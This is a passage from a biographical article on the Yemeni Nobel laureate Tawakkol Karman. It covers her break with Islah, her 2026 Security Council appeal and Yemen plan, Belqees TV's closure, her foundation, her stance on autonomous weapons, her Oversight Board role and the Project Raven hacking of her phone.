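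Karman later criticised the party's leaders more harshly. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, Islah's president and secretary-general met the rulers of Abu Dhabi. In a letter quoted on her website, she told them to pray for Khashoggi, because without his blood those rulers would never have shaken their hands (*Tawakkol Karman sends letter to president and secretary-general of the Islah Party*). In a post on the party's 30th anniversary in 2020, also reported on her website, she referred to Islah as "your party" and urged members to replace an ageing leadership that had become "a mere puppet of Riyadh" (*Tawakkol Karman calls on Islamic Islah party members to change leadership*).

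Neither Islah nor Karman appears to have announced her reinstatement or resignation. She is probably still formally suspended, but she has acted as an outsider since 2018.

### The charge that she serves the Brotherhood

Suspicion of her in the Gulf continued after she left Islah. *On freezing of Tawakkol Karman’s membership* (2018), a column published by the Saudi-owned broadcaster Al Arabiya, called her ties to a Qatari and Turkish agenda, and to its Brotherhood affiliates, "well-known". It also said that her Nobel Prize had devalued the award and that her tone towards the coalition resembled the Houthis'.

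The charge is partly true. Karman held a senior post in a party with the Brotherhood at its core, and she defended Morsi's right to finish his term. She also lives in Turkey, whose government supported the Brotherhood. None of this shows that she takes instructions from the movement, and much of her record suggests otherwise. She opposed letting al-Zindani speak in Change Square, backed the crowds who wanted Morsi to resign, and publicly insulted Islah's leaders. The timing of the column also matters, since a Saudi-owned outlet published it just after she accused Saudi Arabia of occupying her country.

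In response to claims of foreign influence, Karman described her links with American officials and with activists in Europe and the Arab world as "ties among equals" and said she was nobody's subordinate. This answer does not directly address the Brotherhood. She came closer in 2011, when she told Filkins that the uprising was a youth movement and not a religious one, although that remark concerned the movement more than her own loyalties.

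### August 2026 at the Security Council

A truce the UN brokered in April 2022 kept Yemen's front lines fairly quiet for four years. It began to fail in July 2026, after an Iranian aircraft landed in Sana'a without the recognised government's permission. Air strikes on the city's airport followed, and the Houthis fired missiles at Saudi Arabia and attacked ships in the Red Sea. On 7 August, the UN envoy warned that the risk of large-scale war was at its highest since the truce (Grundberg, 2026, *Statement attributable to the UN Special Envoy for Yemen*).

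Denmark, which held the Security Council presidency that month, invited Karman to brief the Council on 13 August. The day before, Security Council Report's *What's In Blue* (2026) still listed a civil society representative among the expected speakers. The only briefers at the meeting were Grundberg and the UN's humanitarian chief, Tom Fletcher. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Middle East (Yemen)* (2026), Denmark's representative said near the end that she was "genuinely surprised" by the "strong opposition" to Karman, but she did not name the states responsible.

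Denmark's delegation then introduced Karman to reporters outside the chamber. A journalist asked her which countries had blocked her. "I don't know, and I don't want to know," she replied, in the United Nations' *Informal comments to the media by Tawakkol Karman*. She suggested that the people afraid of her voice were those who had committed crimes in Yemen. Her answer does little to identify the objectors, because her prepared statement criticised Iran, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and the Yemeni government, and a Council member could have objected on behalf of any of them.

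Later that month she did put her case to Council members at a separate meeting, which the news site Arabi21 reported on 25 August in *بعد منعها من مخاطبة مجلس الأمن* (2026). Her foundation, TKIF, said the meeting lasted 90 minutes and that representatives of all five permanent members attended. TKIF's account sets out her arguments at length but includes none of the diplomats' replies, so it is not evidence that she changed anyone's mind.

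### Her plan for Yemen

Karman's prepared statement opens with the scale of the suffering. More than 22 million Yemenis need humanitarian aid, over 18 million face acute food insecurity and over 4 million children are out of school. She traced all of this to one root cause, the collapse of the state. On that view, aid and ceasefires can limit the damage, but only a working state can end it. She blamed every party to the war, though not equally:

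| Party | What she blames it for | What she wants from it |
|---|---|---|
| Houthis | Overthrowing the transition in 2014, abducting civilians, recruiting children, laying millions of landmines | Give up their weapons, free detainees and become a political party |
| Iran | Prolonging the war by arming and financing the Houthis | End that support |
| Recognised government | Poor performance, internal divisions, running the country from abroad | Unite its forces and govern from inside Yemen |
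| Saudi-led coalition and UAE | Weakening the government and causing armed groups outside it to multiply | Stop arming and financing such groups |
| Security Council and other states | Failing to enforce Council resolutions or protect civilians | Enforce sanctions and support investigations of all sides |

She assigned "primary responsibility" to the Houthis, which is hard to dispute because they took the capital by force within a year of sitting in the National Dialogue Conference. Her language about Saudi Arabia was milder than before, and the prepared statement does not use the word "occupation" for the coalition. Speaking to reporters, she also welcomed a coalition of Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Pakistan to protect Red Sea shipping and said more countries should join. The renewed Houthi attacks may have changed her priorities, or she may have been choosing her words for governments whose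 help she needed.

She asked the Council to consider a special international court for war crimes and crimes against humanity in Yemen. The request extends her earlier argument against immunity for Saleh, and such a court could try these crimes even though Yemen never joined the International Criminal Court. But the Council would have to agree to create it, and both sides in the war have sympathisers on the Council. On 13 August the United States said it stood firmly with Saudi Arabia, while Russia called the coalition's bombing of Sana'a airport excessive.

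Karman bases her demand that women make up at least 30% of negotiators and decision-makers on the National Dialogue Conference and Resolution 1325. Later peace talks never reached that share. The government had recently appointed three women as ministers, the first in six years, including Yemen's first female foreign minister, Afrah al-Zouba. Karman welcomed the appointments but said they would not be enough unless women also took part in every stage of peacemaking.

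### Getting the Houthis to disarm

The rest of the plan depends on disarmament. Yemen cannot have a single army, or hold free elections across its territory, while the Houthis keep their own forces. Karman proposed letting them compete for power like anyone else once they had given up their weapons and militias. "Restoring the state does not mean eradication or endless war," TKIF quoted her as telling Council members.

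She has a strong argument for insisting on this. The Houthis were still armed when they signed the unity-government deal in 2014, and a few months later they held the presidential palace. She fears that another agreement with an armed movement would give it legitimacy and leave it free to do the same.

She was less clear about when the Houthis should disarm. In the prepared statement, a political process will require disarmament, while in TKIF's account disarmament is a condition for taking part in politics at all. Talks may never happen if the Houthis must disarm first, but if they disarm at the end, diplomats must spend months or years negotiating with them as an armed authority, which is what she warned against. She also did not explain who would collect the weapons or protect the Houthis from their many enemies afterwards.

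Her proposed court makes the bargain even harder to reach, because Houthi commanders who expect a trial have another reason to keep their forces. But it would avoid repeating the mistake of 2011, when Yemen's politicians gave Saleh immunity in exchange for his departure and he used his freedom to help wreck the transition.

She mainly wanted outside pressure, with the Council enforcing its sanctions and pressing foreign states to cut off weapons, money and training. The Council had already tried much of this. Since 2015, Resolution 2216 had demanded that the Houthis withdraw from the areas they had seized and hand over weapons taken from the state, and Bahrain cited it at the August meeting as a basis for any settlement. Russia, which can veto Council resolutions, said at the same meeting that "maximum pressure" on any party had long proved ineffective in Yemen. Grundberg asked for a ceasefire,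 an end to the economic conflict and a new political process, but did not list disarmament among his requirements.

In September the Houthis launched a major offensive. By 10 September they had captured another important Red Sea port and taken eight UN vehicles from an aid hub there, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). A month later the government said it had retaken the port of Mocha, but fighting was growing around Taiz and more than 200,000 people had fled their homes, Global Issues reported. Government forces responded with an operation called Dawn of Yemen. Their spokesman counted 874 strikes, 744 of them by artillery, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Yemeni Govt Forces Expand Operations as Houthis Face Fighting on Multiple Fronts* (2026). But by late November the Houthis were advancing on Aden, the government's interim capital.

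The offensive supports Karman's warning on 13 August that a truce which left the causes of the war untouched could collapse into full-scale fighting, though Grundberg had given much the same warning six days earlier. The offensive also weakens the case for her remedy, because a movement that is gaining ground has little reason to give up its army and compete in elections instead. Despite its faults, the truce she called fragile had given civilians their longest respite of the war.

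*Are Yemen's warring parties any closer to peace as they trade attacks?* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by Dominican Republic Post, sets out the terms both sides had published by 30 November. The Houthis proposed a full ceasefire, open ports and airports, the release of all prisoners, and oil exports to pay public salaries. They wanted to agree this with Riyadh, bypassing the Yemeni government. The coalition told them to negotiate with that government on a stalled UN plan covering many of the same points, and said the war could then end "tomorrow". Neither side's terms included disarmament.

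Yemen's leader vowed to keep fighting until the Houthis were beaten, whereas Karman had asked for a political solution. Victory might disarm the Houthis, but it was not close. On 2 December, UN envoy Grundberg spoke of a "downward spiral" (Massoud, *UN envoy says Yemen war has entered 'downward spiral'*, 2026). Three days later, the army announced another 553 operations and claimed to have killed 121 Houthi fighters (Arab News, *Yemeni army reports 553 operations against Houthis, claims 121 fighters killed*, 2026).

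## Media, charity and international work from exile

### Belqees TV

Karman has followed the war from Istanbul, where her own satellite channel reported on it for ten years. She had the idea for the channel before her exile. Soon after the Nobel announcement in 2011, she went to Qatar, met Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, now the emir, and asked the Doha Centre for Media Freedom to help her set up a television and radio station. She wanted the station to support women journalists and train Yemeni reporters. She called it Belqees, the Arabic name of the Queen of Sheba.

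Accounts of Belqees TV's launch differ. According to a photo caption in Al-Monitor's *Turkish journalist attacked after criticizing nationalist figure* (2021), the channel opened in Istanbul in 2014, after the Houthis seized its studio in Sana'a. Almawqea Post's *Belqees TV Announces Suspension of Its Broadcast Due to Compelling, Uncontrollable Circumstances* (2025) gives 11 February 2015, the anniversary of what many Yemenis celebrate as the start of the 2011 uprising. Both could be right if Karman founded the company in 2014 and it went on air the following February. By 2018 it employed about 135 people in Istanbul, many of them exiles from other countries.

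Its reporters in Yemen faced the greatest risks. CPJ's *Belqees TV* covers two deaths in 2018. A missile allegedly fired by the Houthis killed the photographer Mohammad al-Qadasi near Taiz in January, and the camera operator Abdullah al-Qadry died after a missile attack in Bayda province in April. Karman also counts Abdullah Qabil among the channel's dead. He died in 2015 when an air strike hit the building where his kidnappers were holding him.

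Belqees's funding probably came from Qatar. Qaid (2024), in *Funding Journalism in Yemen*, lists the station among the Islah-affiliated media that Qatar funds, and Sheba Intelligence's *Journalism in Yemen* also calls it Qatar-financed. CPJ describes it as privately owned, which does not rule out foreign funding. Outsiders cannot check the amounts because no Yemeni television station publishes annual accounts.

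On the channel's third anniversary, Karman said it had reported Yemenis' suffering without bias, according to her website. The channel did not take one side in the war. Adnan Alkhadher's satirical show mocked both the Houthis and the Saudi-led coalition, as Tawakkol Karman's *Nobel laureate condemns attacks on journalist Alkhadher in Istanbul* reported after unknown men assaulted him. Qaid's label fits the channel's early years better than its later ones, since Karman publicly attacked Islah's leaders from 2018 on.

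Belqees criticised both the coalition and the Houthis, but this did not make it independent of its funder. Saudi Arabia and the UAE broke off relations with Qatar in 2017, so the channel's hostility to both sides suited Qatar as well as Karman. Such ties were normal in Yemeni television. Of the 32 satellite channels Qaid counted, parties to the conflict owned 24, and the six independent ones generally avoided news and politics.

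Almawqea Post credits Belqees with more than a million subscribers and 300 million views on YouTube, where it was the only Yemeni channel to stream live around the clock. Belqees also had over three million followers on Facebook.

### The Moroccan complaint and the closure

In autumn 2025 young Moroccans protested in the streets for better health care and schools. Karman called their protests a revolution. "The protests in Morocco are approaching the palace," she wrote on Facebook, and she saluted the "revolutionary Moroccan people". The Club of Lawyers in Morocco responded by filing a criminal complaint with Turkish prosecutors that accused her of inciting violence and terrorism and of insulting a foreign head of state. Zouiten (2025) reported the complaint on 27 October in *Moroccan Lawyers Club Files Complaint Against Nobel Laureate for Inciting Violence*.

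According to Le7tv's *Moroccan Bar Association Files Complaint in Turkey Against Tawakkol Karman*, the lawyers also alleged that her posts on X had called for a "Moroccan intifada" and a "purification by blood". They wanted prosecutors to summon her and, if necessary, detain her.

The Facebook post is provocative, since a crowd nearing a king's palace sounds like a threat to the king, but it does not tell anyone to use force. Her accusers say she called for purification by blood, which would be much more serious. A reader would need the full Arabic post to judge whether she was urging bloodshed or describing what protesters had suffered.

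On 28 November Belqees broadcast its last news bulletin from Istanbul and went off the air. In a statement carried in Yemen Monitor's *Yemeni TV Channel Announces Broadcast Suspension Due to 'Force Majeure' Reasons*, the channel cited circumstances beyond its control but did not name them. It called itself "biased only towards the Yemeni people" and said that various authorities had confiscated its offices in Sana'a and Aden.

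Mourad Elajouti, the president of the lawyers' club, connected the closure to his complaint. He told Assahifa that the closure, the seizure of equipment and a judicial investigation suggested that Turkey was treating the matter as a criminal case (*Turkey Halts Belqees TV Broadcast as Morocco Files Incitement Complaint Against Karman*). He presented this as his own reading, and the article quotes no Turkish official.

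The timing supports his claim, and so does Turkey's record. In 2021, while repairing relations with Cairo, Turkey told Egyptian opposition channels in Istanbul to soften their coverage. But losing a funder would also be a circumstance beyond the channel's control, and Sheba Intelligence had reported layoffs at Belqees well before the complaint. The complaint probably contributed to the closure, but the evidence for a direct link comes mainly from him, and he has an interest in claiming one.

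Karman had not responded directly to the shutdown when Assahifa published its report. The channel promised to continue online until it could return to television. The Belqees website was still covering the war on 10 September 2026, when it reported clashes near Mocha. Karman was able to travel to New York that August, whatever Turkish prosecutors did with the complaint.

### The Tawakkol Karman Foundation

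Karman's charity, the Tawakkol Karman Foundation (TKIF), has run an education programme called Leaders for Future since 2019. TKIF reports that nine rounds of English-language scholarships included 10,000 students of various nationalities. In October 2024 it opened a school complex in Taiz, also named after Belqees, which it said had cost one billion Yemeni rials to build and furnish. That was about half a million dollars at the exchange rate in government-held areas.

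Outsiders can easily check that the school building exists. The foundation said it had paid the whole cost, but that does not show who gave the foundation the money. The scholarship figure also comes from the foundation. It counts the students included in the scheme, so it does not show how many finished a course or learned much English.

Karman and the MBI Al Jaber Foundation have also offered Yemenis undergraduate and postgraduate scholarships at Istanbul Aydın University. After the earthquake of 6 February 2023 in Turkey and Syria, she worked with Turkey's disaster agency, AFAD, to put up 50 temporary shelters, and TKIF sent relief convoys to both countries. The shelters were up within a week or so, though they could help only a tiny share of the people left homeless.

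TKIF's work is also political. In October 2025 it published the closing statement of a conference of Yemeni researchers under the slogan "No imam but knowledge". The slogan was evidently aimed at the Houthis, whose opponents accuse them of wanting to bring back the imams, the religious rulers who governed northern Yemen until 1962. TKIF also serves partly as a platform for its founder, and publicised Karman's meeting with Security Council members in August 2026.

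### Campaigning with other laureates

Karman belongs to the Nobel Women's Initiative, a group of women Nobel Peace Prize laureates who campaign together. The group sent a delegation to Palestine and Jordan in April 2025. In its *Nobel Peace Prize Women Laureates Statement for Lasting Peace Justice* (2025), Karman called standing "in action with the people of Palestine" the test of shared humanity. In May 2024, she had accused the world of keeping silent about genocide in Gaza.

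Her speeches abroad have increasingly been about authoritarian government everywhere. In February 2026 she spoke in Berlin about a new index ranking countries on women's rights (*Mrs. Tawakkol Karman's Address at the World Forum on Democracy*). She objected to the index placing the United Kingdom among the advanced nations, arguing that a state cannot claim full commitment to women's rights if it protects them at home while supporting governments that suppress them abroad. She also called Donald Trump "a corrupt, despotic, fascist president" and asked for a UN Security Council without vetoes.

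She has a point about hypocrisy, and her argument follows from her Nobel lecture, in which she tied women's rights to political freedom. Her argument is weaker as advice to the makers of an index, because a score that mixed British foreign policy with British law would be a poorer measure of how women live in Britain. Two separate scores would also make the hypocrisy easier to see.

### Drones and autonomous weapons

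In August 2013, the United States stepped up its years-long campaign of drone strikes on suspected al-Qaeda members in Yemen, and Karman called for an immediate halt. She argued that using drones in populated areas violated human rights and international law, and that the strikes undermined Yemen's sovereignty and helped al-Qaeda find recruits. She objected to American policy rather than to autonomous weapons, since people pilot these drones remotely and decide when to fire.

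In spring 2014, Karman signed a statement calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone could build them. Such weapons would select and attack targets without human intervention. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots announced the statement in *Time for international action on killer robots* on 12 May 2014, the day before the first multilateral talks on the subject opened in Geneva. Fourteen individual Peace Prize winners and six organisations had signed.

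The full text appears in Afri's *Nobel Peace Laureates Call for Preemptive Ban on Autonomous Weapons*. The laureates acknowledged the arguments that such weapons would keep soldiers out of danger, would not tire or become afraid, and might be cheaper than crewed systems. But they argued that governments might go to war more easily if machines did the killing, and that civilians would then bear more of the harm. They also expected a new arms race, and asked whether the commander, the manufacturer or the company that wrote the software would be responsible for an unlawful killing.

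The argument about easier wars is plausible, but it also applies to piloted drones, which keep the attacker's soldiers safe too. The question of responsibility is more specific to autonomous weapons. When a drone pilot fires unlawfully, a court can at least look for the people who gave and carried out the order. When a weapon chooses its own target, each person involved could plausibly blame another.

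Karman's signature shows that she supported a ban on autonomous weapons, but not that she had her own theory about them. The statement draws heavily on a Human Rights Watch report and endorses a campaign that the Nobel Women's Initiative co-founded. Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines, presented the statement at the Geneva talks. Williams then complained, in an article reprinted in Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* (2014), that none of the 18 experts invited to the talks was a woman. Norway was the only government to protest officially, citing Resolution 1325, on which the Nobel committee had based Karman's prize.

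Twelve years later, no treaty banning these weapons is in force. Governments have kept discussing them under the same Convention on Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a few opponents can delay an agreement. Their expert group had until 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement for a review conference due that November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the same year.

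### The Oversight Board and online speech

On 6 May 2020 Karman became one of the first 20 members of the Oversight Board, which Facebook (now Meta) created to review decisions about what stays on its platforms. The board has no part in running the company. In 2025, according to Zouiten, some of the Moroccans angry with her demanded her removal from "Meta's board", presumably meaning the Oversight Board.

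People who disagree with Meta's decision on a post must first appeal to the company. They can then appeal to the Oversight Board, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board accepts only a small fraction of cases and assigns each one to a panel of members. A majority of the whole Board must approve the panel's draft decision. Meta must follow the ruling on the post itself unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules, which Meta must respond to publicly but may refuse.

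Saudi media attacked Karman as soon as the Board announced her appointment, largely repeating a years-old accusation that she served the Muslim Brotherhood. She said she hoped she would not end up like Jamal Khashoggi. Her critics overestimated her power in the post, because one of 20 members could not decide what Arabs were allowed to say on Facebook.

She was still speaking as a member in May 2023, and her Moroccan critics evidently believed she was one in October 2025. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each, so she could stay until 2029, but it is uncertain whether she was still serving at the end of 2026.

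The Board has repeatedly criticised automated moderation, in which software removes posts, often without a person checking them. In January 2021 it faulted Instagram's systems for deleting a Brazilian post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples, and asked the company to tell users when software had removed their posts. Later that year it took up the case of an Egyptian user who had shared an Al Jazeera report about Hamas's armed wing, and called for an independent review of moderation in Arabic and Hebrew, including the use of automation. The consultancy BSR did the review and found in 2022 that Meta had removed too much Arabic content.

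In 2024 the Board considered Meta's rule on *shaheed*, an Arabic word often translated as "martyr" that accounted for more removals on Meta's platforms than any other word or phrase. Meta had treated the word as praise whenever it referred to anyone on the company's list of dangerous people. The Board recommended ending this blanket rule because the word has several meanings and people also use it in news reports and for victims of violence.

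These are the Board's positions. The Board does not reveal which members sat on a panel, so the positions cannot be attributed to Karman, even though she speaks Arabic and has an obvious interest in the subject.

Karman stated her views most clearly in a May 2023 video address, *Tawakkol Karman speech at Nobel Prize Summit*. She said that Facebook, Twitter and YouTube had helped Arabs organise protests and document abuses in 2011, before governments learned to use them for surveillance and smears. She said fake accounts and pro-government influencers had targeted Khashoggi, the journalist Ghada Oueiss and herself.

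Karman wanted technology companies to have clear procedures for removing disinformation that could cause real-world harm, and to resist governments' demands for censorship. These aims can conflict, because governments usually justify censorship by pointing to harm. The Moroccan lawyers did this two years later, when they described her posts as incitement and asked Turkey to seize them. Karman also asked for published rules, which would make abuse harder, but someone would still have to decide whether a post about a crowd near a palace was dangerous.

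Her position had also shifted since 2006, when she argued that trying to stop offensive cartoons from circulating was futile. She now accepted that companies should remove some falsehoods, though she still did not advocate banning offensive material.

Karman has said little about artificial intelligence. In October 2021, she gave a keynote at a University of Chicago forum whose sessions covered AI and security. UChicago News' *Nobel laureate explains how misinformation helped spur a humanitarian catastrophe* (2021) reports that she spoke about Yemen's war and the misinformation surrounding it. The Berlin forum in 2026 had AI in its title, but her address did not discuss it. In November 2024, TKIF began a six-session course on AI for young job seekers. More than 800 people attended the first session, according to the Tawakkol Karman Foundation (2024).

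Other laureates have gone much further. In July 2026, a Nobel laureates' assembly at the Vatican produced the Rome Declaration, which called for a treaty to keep meaningful human control over nuclear weapons as armed forces adopt AI. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) does not mention Karman among those involved.

### Project Raven

Karman had personal experience of the surveillance she described in 2023. In January 2019 Reuters revealed that Project Raven, a secret Emirati programme that employed former American intelligence operatives, had hacked her iPhone. The programme spied on foreign governments, militants and critics of the UAE's rulers.

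The team used a tool called Karma, which let an operator collect photos, emails, text messages and location data from a phone by entering the target's phone number or email address. The target usually did not have to click on anything. Reuters reported that the team had also used Karma against Sheikh Tamim, whom Karman had met in 2011 while seeking help for her television station.

Karman told Reuters that she had received repeated warnings about attempts to hack her social media accounts, but that she was shocked to learn Americans had helped the UAE monitor her. In September 2021 three former American operatives agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to resolve US criminal charges over their hacking work for the UAE.
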